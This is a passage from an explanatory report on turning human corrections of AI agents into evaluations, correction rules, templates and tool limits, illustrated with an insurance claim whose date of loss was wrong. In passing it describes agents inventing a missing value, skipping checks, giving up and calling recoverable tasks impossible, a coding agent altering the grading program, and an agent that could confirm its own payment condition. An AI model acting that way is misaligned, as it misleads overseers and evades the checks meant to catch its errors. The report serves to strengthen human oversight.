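With live annotations, the share of incorrect responses fell by about a fifth, from 14.9% to 11.8%. Offline annotations alone produced between 41% and 70% of each gain in the table, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the live process. The test cases also came from the live pilot, which may favour the model that learned from the same employees' judgments.

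Much of the remaining advantage seems to come from discarding bad annotations. The team used a language model to filter out 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the writing model. Without this filter, the live and offline annotations gave identical results on three of the five measures (the two for finding documents and the one for citations). An insurer that saved every correction without checking it might therefore gain little from collecting them during live work.

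In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's responses 60% of the time and the original's 33%. The rate at which employees adopted suggestions rose by 4.5% over the original system's. Zhao and colleagues don't report the original system's rate or the rate for the version with offline annotations.

Employees' preferences were also an unreliable guide on their own. An employee may like the tone of a response but not trust it enough to send it. When the team trained the writing model on responses that employees had clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred responses that employees had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137.

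In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with employees' notes on missing knowledge 76.5% of the time when the employees wrote them during the case, and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. Timing made almost no difference for the other annotations. In the burst pipe case, the insurer should therefore ask the handler to record the page of the plumber's report while the claim is still open, and could leave less urgent questions until later.

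The pilot was short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that employees may tire of annotating. They propose making annotation optional in future and applying statistical corrections, because the cases people choose to annotate are not typical.

### Accountants' edits to tax returns

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. An agent extracts figures from clients' documents and drafts their tax returns. For each field, the system records the value the agent proposed, the accountant's change, and the value in the filed return.

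The two values can differ even when the agent made no mistake. The accountant may have had a personal preference, or another program may have carried the figure forward from last year's return. The system therefore groups similar differences and waits for a pattern. For example, accountants repeatedly had to fill in the number of days a client had rented out a property. After people reviewed this pattern, it became a set of test cases. OpenAI's coding agent Codex looked for the cause, changed the software, and ran targeted and regression tests. An engineer then reviewed the change.

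Waiting for a correction to recur keeps one accountant's habit from becoming the procedure for everyone. It may also leave a rare but expensive mistake uncorrected for a long time, and the burst pipe error could well be one such mistake.

The tool processed 7,000 returns in one tax season. At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and within six weeks 86% did. Easier cases are a less likely explanation for the improvement because the returns became more complex over the season, but the report gives no separate figures for simple and complex returns.

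The measurement could overstate the improvement in two ways. First, the filed return serves as the correct answer, so a wrong figure that the accountant misses counts as right. If 10% of fields were wrong and accountants caught 54% of them, as participants did in the third Magentic-UI study, the measured error rate would be only 5.4%. If the accountants came to trust the tool and checked less, the score would rise even though the drafts were no better. Second, Codex may also change the program that marks the fields when that program has been counting harmless differences as errors. This can be a legitimate repair, but a fair comparison would mark the early returns again with the new program.

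Srinivasan and colleagues also say that the tool saves accountants about a third of their preparation time and increases the number of returns they complete by about half. They do not compare these accountants with others who worked without it during the same season. OpenAI sells Codex, so it had an interest in a good result.

### Other explanations for the same gain

Some of the improvement in a before-and-after comparison may come from a new model. If the insurer adds its instruction about dates in the same month that its supplier releases a better model, wrong dates may become rarer whether or not the instruction works. The insurer could test the instruction by running the new model on the same claims with and without it, and may find that it is no longer needed. Verbeek (2026), in *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool*, reports that failures at Lovable, a company whose agent builds software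 for people who can't program, were specific to each family of models, so the team had to look for new failures after every release.

Accuracy can rise because the cases are easier, too. Suppose the agent gets the facts table right in 95% of simple claims and 70% of complex ones. If 60% of claims are simple, it gets 85% right overall. In a quarter when 80% are simple, it gets 90% right, even though the agent hasn't changed. Companies can avoid mistaking this for improvement by reporting simple and complex cases separately.

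Feedback is also selective. NVIDIA's employees rated only about one answer in 21, and Shukla and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a bad answer than a good one. A fall in complaints could mean that the assistant has improved, or that dissatisfied employees have stopped using or rating it. In a claims department, handlers correct only the errors they notice. The company would then fix those errors and the correction rate would fall, but the errors that handlers tend to miss would remain.

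Staff learn during the same period. Accountants may upload tidier documents once they know what the agent handles poorly, and compliance experts may learn which questions it answers well. This benefits the company, but it comes from the staff's experience, so a new employee using the same corrected agent would not get the benefit.

Companies are also most likely to start a correction project after an unusually bad period. Some of the improvement would then have happened anyway, as results returned to their normal level.

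A comparison group deals with most of these problems. If the insurer gives the new instruction to half of its offices, the effect is

effect = (after − before, with the instruction) − (after − before, without it)

If the share of correct tables rises from 80% to 90% in the offices with the instruction and from 80% to 87% in the others, the instruction accounts for 3 of the 10 points. This is true only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the insurer chooses at random which offices get the instruction.

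Lovable tests individual pieces of stored guidance in this way. Its agent can consult a library of known problems and solutions, and a person reviews each new entry. According to Verbeek, an early version cut the rate at which users got stuck by 5% and raised the rate at which they published their projects by 2%. Entries became outdated as software packages changed, and the agent began to pass on old solutions. The company now withholds each entry at random from some requests and removes entries that make little difference or do harm. Language models judge whether a user is stuck, and the team checks their judgments against hand-labelled conversations.

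The insurer would need a large sample to do the same for a rare error. If 2% of claims had a wrong date of loss and the instruction halved that, it would need about 2,300 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with 1,000 claims a day would have enough within a week, but someone would have to check all 4,600 tables, including the ones that looked right. The insurer may also not want to withhold a correction it believes in from real claims. It could instead run both versions of the agent on each claim and let only the corrected version's output reach the customer.

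## Corrections turned into rules and templates

Software applies a rule every time its condition holds, whereas an agent can load a written instruction and still fail to follow it. Rules are therefore a natural choice when the guidance was adequate but the agent ignored it, which would count as a failure of procedure under Meta's cause test. However, a badly chosen rule causes harm every time it is applied. Pathology laboratories have used correction rules since the early 1990s, so they have a much longer record than any language-model agent.

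### A correction layer outside the agent

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud that lets an expert correct an agent's output without an engineer changing the agent. The example agent processes invoices in nine stages. It classifies the documents, extracts the data, runs four rounds of checks, converts the line items to standard categories, produces a decision and writes an audit log. Each stage saves a numbered file, from "01_classification" to "09_audit_log", so an expert who sees a wrong decision can look back through the files for the stage that caused it.

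An investigation step then compares the agent's work with a rulebook written in plain language. Software first checks whether the agent took each value from the right source. A language model then looks for breaches of the rulebook, and the system reports a breach only if three separate runs find it. Repetition removes random false alarms, but a model that misunderstands the rulebook may make the same mistake all three times. Cases that score below 60% for compliance stop there, and the rest go to a correction layer, which produces a corrected output and keeps the original beside it.

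Each rule in this layer has conditions and an action. The conditions use 21 operators, including tests for whether a field equals a value, contains a phrase, exceeds a number, appears on a list or is empty. A condition can also compare one field with another. A rule triggers only if all its conditions hold, so applying the same action in either of two situations generally takes two rules. Matching doesn't use a language model, so the same output always triggers the same rules.

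The action can take three forms:

| Action | Where the new content comes from | Possible use in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Set a field | A fixed value in the rule | Replace an outdated department code |
| Repair chosen fields | A language model | Work out the right date of loss |
| Resume a run that stopped too early | A language model, which continues from that point | Finish a claim that the agent wrongly rejected at intake |

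To prevent conflicts, every rule has a scope, and at most one rule per scope can fire on a case. Before saving a new rule, the software checks for duplicate identifiers, equal priorities within a scope and overlaps with existing rules. When rules from several scopes match, the software combines their actions into one plan. It resumes stopped runs first, then repairs fields, then sets fixed values. A case therefore needs at most two calls to a language model, no matter how many rules match.

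### The rule for the burst pipe

Setting a fixed value would not work for the date of loss, because a rule that always entered 26 February would be wrong for almost every other claim. The insurer needs a rule that recognises the confusion between the two dates and has a model repair the result:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Date of loss |
| Condition 1 | The claim type equals "water damage" |
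| Condition 2 | The date of loss equals the reporting date |
| Condition 3 | The repair report gives a date of damage earlier than the reporting date |
| Action | A model rereads the accounts of the incident and repairs the date of loss, the recommendation and the letter |
| Record | The approver, the time, and the burst pipe claim as the case that prompted the rule |

The rule's action has to cover the recommendation and the letter as well as the date, because Agent Gym collects all the matching rules before it changes anything. Suppose a second rule declines any claim for a loss before the policy started. That rule would not match, because the date is still 4 March when Agent Gym collects the rules, and the corrected output could show a loss on 26 February with a recommendation to pay.

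Another problem is that the correction layer runs after the agent has finished. That works for an agent that only produces a decision, but the insurer's agent also issues the payment. The insurer would have to hold the payment until the layer had run, or apply the rules right after the facts table.

The third condition also assumes that the agent recorded the date in the plumber's report in a separate field. If the agent never opened the report, that field is empty and the rule doesn't fire, so the rule catches the error only when the agent found both dates and chose the wrong one. Even then, the repair may fail, because the model that rereads the file can make the same mistake.

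### From a comment to an approved rule

In Agent Gym, the expert opens a case and describes the mistake in ordinary language. A language model reads the comment alongside the case, the existing rules and the rulebook, and proposes conditions. The proposal then goes through three checks:

1. Software checks that the rule has the right format.
2. Software checks that the rule matches the case the expert corrected. If it doesn't, the model broadens the conditions.
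3. Software runs the conditions on a sample of other cases. If any of them match, the model adds conditions to exclude them.

This cycle can repeat up to three times. If other cases still match, the expert sees the rule with a warning. The expert can approve the rule or ask for a revision, which goes through the same checks. The model can't skip these checks because they are part of the program rather than the model's instructions. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues also suggest that a manager approve the rule as well in some cases, and they require wider approval for changes to the rulebook or the agent.

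Suppose the model first proposes only conditions 1 and 2 for the burst pipe. In a sample of 50 claims, six others match because the owners phoned on the day of the damage. The model adds condition 3, and those six no longer match.

But the model could have excluded the six claims in a worse way, by adding the plumber's name or a narrow range of repair costs to the rule. Agent Gym narrows invoice rules by similar details, such as the vendor's name, the amount or the type of service. The narrowed rule might pass every check but never apply to another claim. Only the expert can see that such a condition has nothing to do with the reason for the correction.

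The software also treats every other match as unintended. If one of the six claims had the same wrong date and its handler had missed it, the narrowing would exclude that claim too. An insurer would do better to have someone read the matches first.

### What a clean sample can miss

A small sample can miss a rule's errors, just as a small regression suite can. These checks therefore don't guarantee that a rule is correct before an expert approves it, although Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues say they do. If a rule wrongly affects a share *q* of all cases, a random sample of *n* cases has a (1−q)ⁿ chance of including none of the affected cases, which is about 60% for the earlier example of 1% and 50 cases. At that 1% rate, an insurer with 1,000 claims a day would mishandle about ten a day.

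If the rule has no unintended matches among 50 cases, this shows with 95% confidence only that it unintentionally matches fewer than about 5.8% of cases. This bound assumes a fresh sample, because retesting the rule on cases the model has already narrowed it to avoid reveals little.

Because matching needs no language model, software could check every stored claim against the conditions instead of only a sample. People would then need to review only the matches. Testing on old claims can't reveal a problem with a new kind of policy, but it would expose most of the mistakes that a sample of 50 misses.

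Google Cloud has published a working implementation for invoices, with a test suite, but the paper reports no measured gain in accuracy. The tests cover operators, actions, format checks, conflict detection and the assessment of a rule's effects on other cases. They can show that the software works as designed, but not whether experts who use it get better decisions.

### What a form can and cannot prevent

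Condition 3 needs a field that an ordinary facts table might not have. Adding the field is a change to the template, and it makes sense when handlers keep making a correction in the same place. A correction can change a template in three main ways:

| Repeated correction | Change to the template | What software can check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers add a missing reporting date | Two required date fields | Both fields contain a date | The same date in both fields, or the two dates reversed |
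| Handlers replace vague causes such as "water" | A list of allowed values, such as "burst pipe" and "gradual leak" | The entry is on the list | The wrong entry from the list |
| Handlers replace dates that came from the call note | A required quotation with a page number | The quotation is on that page and contains the date | A genuine quotation about a different event |

Templates help expose omissions, which made up most of the remaining errors in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison of data extraction. They do little to catch a plausible wrong value. In the burst pipe case, the agent could quote the line in the call note that gives 4 March, and the quotation would pass both software checks. The quotation would still help a reviewer, who could see at once that the line describes a phone call.

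The insurer could go further and forbid the agent to take the date of loss from the call note. That would prevent this error, but in another claim the note may be the only record of when the damage happened. A required field can also encourage an agent to invent an answer, much as the agent in the aquarium task estimated a youth price it couldn't find. The template should therefore allow "not stated" and trigger an escalation whenever the agent chooses it.

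HCLSoftware's *Insurance Claim Processing Agent* shows that a complete form may still contain errors. One agent extracts details such as the accident date, location and type of claim. A second checks that the name, policy number, accident date and estimated damage are present, that the policy is active and covers this type of claim, and that the accident happened within the period of cover. It then approves or rejects the claim for payment. These checks would accept 4 March as the date of the burst pipe, since the field contains a date and that date falls within the period of cover.

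A template can also set the order of steps. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* gives the example of a hospital that requires a test for faulty DNA repair with every new diagnosis of colorectal cancer before anyone signs the final report. A local expert and a chatbot draft the steps as a flowchart that both people and software can read, and the agent turns it into a workflow template. Each patient's case record holds the current step and the information needed to move to the next. An insurer could use the same design to keep a claim at the extraction stage until both dates have a source. This guards against skipped steps, though the agent may still do a step badly.

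Evidence comparing an agent's error rate with and without a template is scarce. The main argument for templates is that software can check whether the output is complete and correctly formatted, though not whether it is true.

### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

In the 1980s, the Garvan Institute in Sydney had a rule-based program that added clinical comments to laboratory reports, and its staff found the rules increasingly hard to maintain. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the method that grew out of this difficulty. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen argued in 1990 that experts justify a conclusion to fit the case in front of them rather than explain how they reached it. A program should therefore collect knowledge one case at a time, when an expert sees a wrong answer.

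The method starts with a default rule. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert enters the right conclusion and adds an exception to the rule that caused the error. The program stores the case with the exception as its "cornerstone case". If the exception later gives a wrong answer, the expert has to choose a feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one. In the original form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

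For the date of loss, the rules could grow like this:

- Default: take the date from the call note.
  - Exception 1: if the repair report gives an earlier date, take that date. (Cornerstone case: the burst pipe.)
    - Exception 2: if the earlier date belongs to damage that someone had already repaired, take the date of the new damage. (Cornerstone case: a later claim that mentions an old leak.)

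The second exception can't change the burst pipe claim, because the handler had to choose a condition that is false for it. The program can also recheck all the cornerstone cases after every change. This gives much the same protection as a regression suite, and likewise doesn't cover kinds of case that nobody has stored.

This structure tolerates imperfect reasons better than a single general rule does. A handler who thinks that the earliest date is always right will write exception 1 too broadly, and the claim with the old leak will expose the mistake, but only if somebody notices that this second claim is wrong. The method makes corrections easier to record but doesn't help reviewers catch more errors.

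In the simplest version, each case follows one path through the tree, and the last rule that holds gives its only conclusion. A later version allows several conclusions for one case, so an expert may have to correct the same mistake in more than one place. Commercial programs can copy the correction automatically. Richards reports that experts usually reach a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

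The approach has spread beyond pathology. YAWL, an open-source workflow program, uses it to choose what happens at decision points. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) applies it to an agent's goals. In one example, the agent does nothing by default, and an expert adds an exception that sends it to dig out a buried person.

### Time, growth and errors over the years

Edwards, Malor and colleagues (1993) wrote in *Peirs* that the difficulty of maintaining rules had limited earlier attempts to automate the interpretation of laboratory reports. Their program went into routine use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, where a pathologist in training built about 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the launch. Of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, the program wrote comments for about 100, which a pathologist then checked.

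According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, pathologists who use the later commercial version typically take a minute or two to add a rule. One collection grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding to it in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which fits the reported time. The largest collection in use has about 16,000 rules.

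*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) found from the vendor's activity logs that experts kept adding rules for years. Adding a rule stayed quick however large or old the collection was, which is an advantage over rule sets where each new rule must be checked for conflicts with the rest. The years of additions also suggest that a company shouldn't expect corrections to end.

These times start once the pathologist has spotted the error and knows which feature of the case explains it. They exclude the time spent reading reports, a few days of training, and the work of connecting the program to the laboratory's system. A claims handler would also take longer to find the right page of a repair report than a pathologist takes to select a number on the screen.

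The error record is harder to interpret. *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013) covers over 7.5 million reports from 185 rule collections in 12 laboratories. Of these reports, 85.4% went out without a manual check, and about 1.1 million still went to a person. The 85.4% figure measures how many reports were released without review, not how many were accurate.

In these laboratories, a pathologist sees how often a comment has gone out unchanged and sets the percentage of such reports that can skip review. The software randomly picks which reports a person still checks. If the insurer used the same method and set the figure at 90% for simple water damage, a handler would still see one claim in ten. The weakness is that a comment may have gone out unchanged because the reviewer was tired, rather than because it was correct.

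The closest figure to a measured error rate in Compton's paper is for Valab, a different program whose developers write rules in advance to cover the patterns they expect. On 591 blood reports, Valab released 29.3% of those that a panel of experts thought a person should check. But individual experts would have released anywhere from 75% to 95% of the reports, so some of Valab's apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

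*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* also reports, from the vendor's documents, that one large laboratory reduced errors in test requests by 73%. Compton helped invent the method and owns a small share of the company, and most of the published figures come from the company or its founders. An IBM comparison of several ways to clean up Indian street addresses adds some support. Ripple-down rules and statistical methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the examples, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole country, perhaps because they reflected what an expert knew about addresses in general.

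Laboratory data suits rules unusually well because the rules mostly test numbers that a machine has measured. A rule about a claim instead tests facts that a language model has extracted from letters and notes, so an extraction error can make the rule apply to the wrong claims or miss the right ones.

### Conflict and retirement

Small faults add up as rules accumulate. Suppose each rule wrongly changes one case in 1,000. Each rule would have a 95% chance of passing a test on 50 random cases. If the faults are independent, 100 such rules would wrongly change about 9.5% of cases, and 500 would change about 39%.

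Ripple-down rules limit this by confining each exception to cases that have already met the conditions above it. Agent Gym's limit of one rule per scope prevents two rules from competing to correct the same thing, but a correct rule may not fire because another took its place. The limit also doesn't stop rules in different scopes from producing a date and a recommendation that contradict each other.

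The two approaches also deal with outdated rules differently. With ripple-down rules, an expert can add a "stopping rule" that cancels an old conclusion and leaves the original rule in place. This preserves the history, but after several policy changes the tree may be full of cancelled conclusions. Agent Gym lets staff switch off or delete a rule, and saves a copy of the whole collection before any change.

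Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose that when a rule fires constantly, engineers should build the correction into the agent and retire the rule. They also propose flagging rules that have not matched for some time, merging rules that overlap, and tracking whether each correction turned out to be right. The current system does none of this automatically. Moving many corrections into an agent's written instructions could create a new problem if the agent follows long lists less reliably.

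The number of times a rule fires is a poor guide to whether the insurer should keep it. The date-of-loss rule might go a year without firing because the error is rare, because a new model no longer makes it, or because someone renamed the field for the reporting date and the condition can no longer match. A rule that fires every day may be correcting a common fault or damaging good work. Richards describes a "credentials" feature that recorded how often each rule had fired and how often the pathologist had accepted the result. The acceptance count is more useful, provided the pathologist checked the results before accepting them.

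The same line of research tried to warn experts about cases the rules were not built to handle. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims for a program that detects when a case is beyond its competence and asks for help. In one version that Richards describes, the program stored the range of past values for each conclusion and warned the pathologist when a new case fell outside it. The designers had to add filters to prevent needless warnings, such as one about a missing value for ovulation when the patient was a man. An insurer could use this method to escalate a claim that arrives eight months after the damage. It would not catch the burst pipe, because a loss on the day of the phone call is normal.

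Rules are difficult to maintain when nobody can get an overview of them. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* examined the tools that staff at Partners, an American hospital network, used to write rules for clinical software. Most of the tools could not produce reports on the rules they held. The study calls for reports on rule use and dependencies, version records, and a standard process for managing rules from creation to retirement.

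Stored cases can pile up in the same way. *A Case Study of Maintenance of a Commercially Fielded Case-Based Reasoning System* (Watson, 2001) describes a collection of past projects that helped engineers specify heating and air-conditioning systems. The collection grew so quickly that it filled with redundant cases, which Watson removed with a simple algorithm. Some others had become obsolete, and database techniques only partly solved that problem.

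An organization can also lose its whole collection of rules for reasons unrelated to their quality. St Vincent's stopped using its program after about four years because a new hospital information system couldn't send cases to it or receive its comments. An insurer that replaces its claims software could lose its rules in the same way unless it keeps their conditions, reasons and original cases in a form that another program can read.

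## Corrections turned into narrower tool access

When an agent's tools are limited, software checks each action before it happens and can refuse it. A rule that corrects the agent's output can't take back a payment that has already been made. Tool limits therefore reduce the damage a mistake can do. They may also make mistakes rarer, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### From a rejected payment to a limit

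To move money, an agent has to write a request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the claim number, amount and recipient. The ordinary software that runs the tool can first check the request against a list of limits, then run it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review.

Suppose a handler rejects the payment for the burst pipe because the date of loss is wrong. The rejection stops only that payment. To stop similar ones, the insurer has to work out which part of the payment request to restrict, and the handler's reason is the best guide.

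| Reason for the rejection | Limit | Valid work it may hold up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should not be paying claims at all | Remove the payment tool | Every payment |
| The agent changed a policy record that it only needed to read | Keep the tool that reads records and remove the one that changes them | Correcting a misspelt name |
| The money was going to the wrong party | Allow payments only to the account on the policy | Paying the plumber directly |
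| The sum was too large to pay unchecked | Require approval above a threshold | Large valid claims |
| The agent tried to pay before it had finished the facts table | Make the payment tool available only in the last stage | An advance for emergency repairs |
| Nobody had checked the date of loss | Refuse to pay until a person has confirmed the date | Valid claims that are waiting for a handler |

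The last row fits the burst pipe case, since the tool, the recipient and the amount were all fine. This limit works only if the confirmation comes from the review screen, because an agent that could fill in the field itself might mark 4 March as confirmed. The software should also store the date the person confirmed and cancel the confirmation if the agent later changes that date. The letter needs the same condition, or the owner could receive a promise of a payment that the insurer then withholds.

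The insurer could apply the limit to fewer claims by holding payments only for losses in the first 14 days of a policy. That would still have stopped this payment, because the wrong date was only three days after the policy began. If losses were spread evenly over a one-year policy, the limit would hold about 38 of every 1,000 claims. But it would have missed the same error if the owner had waited until April to phone.

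A written instruction not to pay before someone confirms the date would be easier to add, but the agent might not follow it. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, share trading and similar work, and found that they often skipped checks before acting. In one example, the agent added items to a shopping cart that already held a banana, then paid without checking what was already there. A condition inside the payment tool applies whether or not the agent checks. It still depends on the reviewer, since a handler who confirms 4 March releases the payment. It also has to cover every tool that can move money.

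### Sorting actions by risk

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers. The insurance examples below are invented.

| Tier | Actions | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts alone | Filling in the facts table |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts and an operator is aware of it | Asking the plumber for a missing report |
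| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person | Paying the claim |

AWS advises companies to write the tiers as policies that software enforces at the gateway, the point where the agent's requests pass to its tools. An automatic filter should remove clear policy violations first, so reviewers mostly see ambiguous cases.

The tiers describe single actions, but the burst pipe error involves two: filling in a date and making a payment that relies on it. Filling in the date is harmless until the payment is made. The approve tier would send the payment to a person, but that person wouldn't be prompted to check the date unless a condition named it. AWS recommends the tiers but gives no measurements of whether they reduce errors.

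### How much damage a limit prevents

The claim that limits reduce damage rests mainly on logic. If software refuses every payment above £1,000, no single wrong payment can exceed £1,000, however badly the agent reasons. But an agent that makes 50 wrong payments of £900 before anyone notices has still paid out £45,000, so the insurer would also need a daily cap.

The cost of a check suggests where to set an approval threshold. If a check costs *c*, a share *e* of payments is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, a check is worthwhile for payments above

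c / (e × d)

Suppose a one-minute check costs 50p and handlers catch 54% of wrong payments, the rate in the third Magentic-UI study. The threshold is about £46 if 2% of payments are wrong, and about £926 if 0.1% are. These figures assume that the insurer never recovers a wrong payment, and they ignore the cost of delay to owners with valid claims.

### Whether fewer tools mean fewer mistakes

An agent with fewer tools has fewer wrong ones to choose from. Most experiments on this vary how many tools the agent sees, which can differ from how many it may use, because software can leave a tool off the list and still let the agent find it by searching.

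Older models did worse with long lists of tools. In *HumanMCP* (2026), small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the right tool about 98% of the time from a list of 10 and about 88% from a list of 100. Newer models are less sensitive to list length. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 150 tasks in customer management, finance and travel, and added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. The table shows the average success rate across four gateways that list every tool.

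| Irrelevant tools added | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% | 87.2% |
| 500 | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 65.3% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.4 lost no accuracy with 500 extra tools, so removing a few dozen irrelevant ones would probably not make an office agent more accurate. Even the drop at 1,500 is uncertain, because the researchers ran each task once and two of the four gateways showed no drop. The extra tools had a much larger effect on token use and time. With GPT-5.4, average tokens per turn rose from 8,300 to 233,300, and time per task rose from 21 to 64 seconds.

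Zheng and colleagues excluded any extra tool that was related to the task, so their result doesn't cover confusion between similar tools. Anthropic says in an engineering post (translated into Japanese by byteflare-co) that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names. An insurer might have this problem with "pay claim" and "pay supplier". Letting the agent search for tools instead of listing them all raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5 in internal tests by Anthropic, which sells this feature. Anthropic notes that searching adds a step, and recommends it when the tool descriptions take up more than 10,000 tokens.

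In a small test, removing real but unhelpful tools made little difference, but removing the useful one as well reduced the number of faults that agents fixed. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, had agents diagnose and repair 25 software faults with varying access to error logs, developers' chat and project tickets. GPT-5.3-Codex fixed eight faults with all three sources, nine with only the logs and six with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed nine, nine and five in the same conditions.

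Other results are harder to interpret. In *ToolMATH* (2026), five distracting tools barely affected recent models, but GPT-5 called a tool on only about 5% of the problems. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 in those with seven, but the scenarios with more tools may have been harder in other ways.

### When the short list is wrong

A short list can leave out a tool that the agent needs. Li and colleagues compared an agent that saw all of more than 300 tools with one that saw only those whose descriptions best matched the request. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

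| Tools the agent saw | Tasks completed | Required changes made | Unwanted changes, relative to required ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
| 60 best matches | 27.7% | 42.0% | 3.0% |
| 30 best matches | 13.5% | 22.2% | 2.8% |

The agent with 30 tools made fewer unwanted changes, but mostly because it did much less. Per required change completed, it made about two and a half times as many unwanted ones. The search tended to miss tools that a task needed indirectly. For example, sending a message could require the agent to look up the recipient's identifier and lift a block first. A search for "pay a claim" might find the payment tool but miss the one that looks up the policy.

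Even when a request needs only one tool, a shorter list involves a trade-off. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests, with shortlists drawn from 370 tools. When the right tool was on the list, the model chose it 93.1% of the time from lists of about two tools and 87.1% of the time from lists of five. But the shorter lists included the right tool less often (76.9% against 84.2%). Overall, the model succeeded on 71.7% of requests with the shorter lists and 73.3% with the longer ones, a difference of two requests.

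In a fixed workflow, the insurer already knows which tools each stage needs. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of showing a model only those tools, using 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks and a set of 100 tools. Four older models completed 83% of tasks on average when they saw every tool, 61% when they saw the five best keyword matches, and 99% when they saw only the tool they needed next. The filter used descriptions of what each tool requires and produces, so in effect it chose the tool for the model. Much of the gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools. In *InData* (2025), larger models did better with 100 tools than with only the ones a question needed.

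These results support matching tools to stages, especially for weaker models, but they don't support cutting tools for its own sake. Neither would have prevented the burst pipe error, because the agent used the right tool to read the file and then took the wrong date from it.

### What Vercel changed besides the number of tools

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025, is often cited as evidence for giving agents fewer tools. Vercel, a web hosting company, has an internal agent that answers employees' questions by writing database queries. The old version's sample code lists 17 tools, for jobs such as finding tables and checking syntax. The new version has two tools, one for running database queries and one for running any command in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

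On five test questions, the old agent succeeded four times and the new one five times. Average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and average token use from about 102,000 to 61,000. But Vercel also removed much of the agent's prompting, its custom search and its handling of context, and gave it direct access to the files that define the company's data. With only five questions and so many changes, the test can't isolate the effect of having fewer tools. Vercel says the new design worked only because those files were already clear and well organised.

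The change also gave the agent broader powers despite leaving it with fewer tools, because a tool that runs any command can do far more than one that checks syntax. The sandbox limits the damage the agent can do. According to Vercel's description of a talk about the agent, its connection to the company's data is also read-only, which limits the damage further. An insurer could similarly let its agent search claim files freely while tightly controlling the payment tool.

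### Blocked work and pressure to widen access

Every limit stops some valid work. If a person had to confirm the date of loss on all 1,000 daily claims, at one minute each, the insurer would need nearly 17 hours of handlers' time each day. Requiring this only in the first 14 days of a policy would reduce the time to 38 minutes.

The agent may also respond badly to a refusal. Li and colleagues found that some models, GPT-5 in particular, gave up after recoverable errors and said the task was impossible. If the payment tool returns only "access denied", the agent might abandon a valid claim. The message should state that a person has to confirm the date, and the software should put the claim in a handler's queue.

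Delays create pressure to remove the limit. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. After a storm, a claims manager handling hundreds of flooded homes might switch off the date condition and forget to restore it. An exception that expires after a few days would be safer.

### When approvals widen access

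Approvals can also widen access gradually. A handler who has approved the same kind of payment many times may choose "always allow", and the agent then makes later payments of that kind without asking. Such a standing permission can easily be too broad, as many Claude Code users' rules are. It should cover only the kind of payment the handler has been approving. If a handler has approved 100 payments of under £300 to policyholders for burst pipes, those approvals give little reason to allow payments to builders, or payments for fire damage, without asking.

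The number of approvals needed depends on how many errors handlers miss. If they approve 100 payments in a row and would have caught every wrong one, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such payments are wrong. If they catch only 54% of wrong payments, that limit rises to about 5.5%. To bring it below 1% at that catch rate, the insurer would need about 550 approvals in a row. About 300 would be enough if someone checked each payment carefully enough to find every error.

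The record behind a standing permission should therefore include:

- the tool, argument values and stage that the approvals covered;
- how many requests people approved, changed and rejected;
- the results of a careful second check on a random sample;
- the versions of the model and the procedure in use at the time;
- the person who granted the permission and the date it expires.

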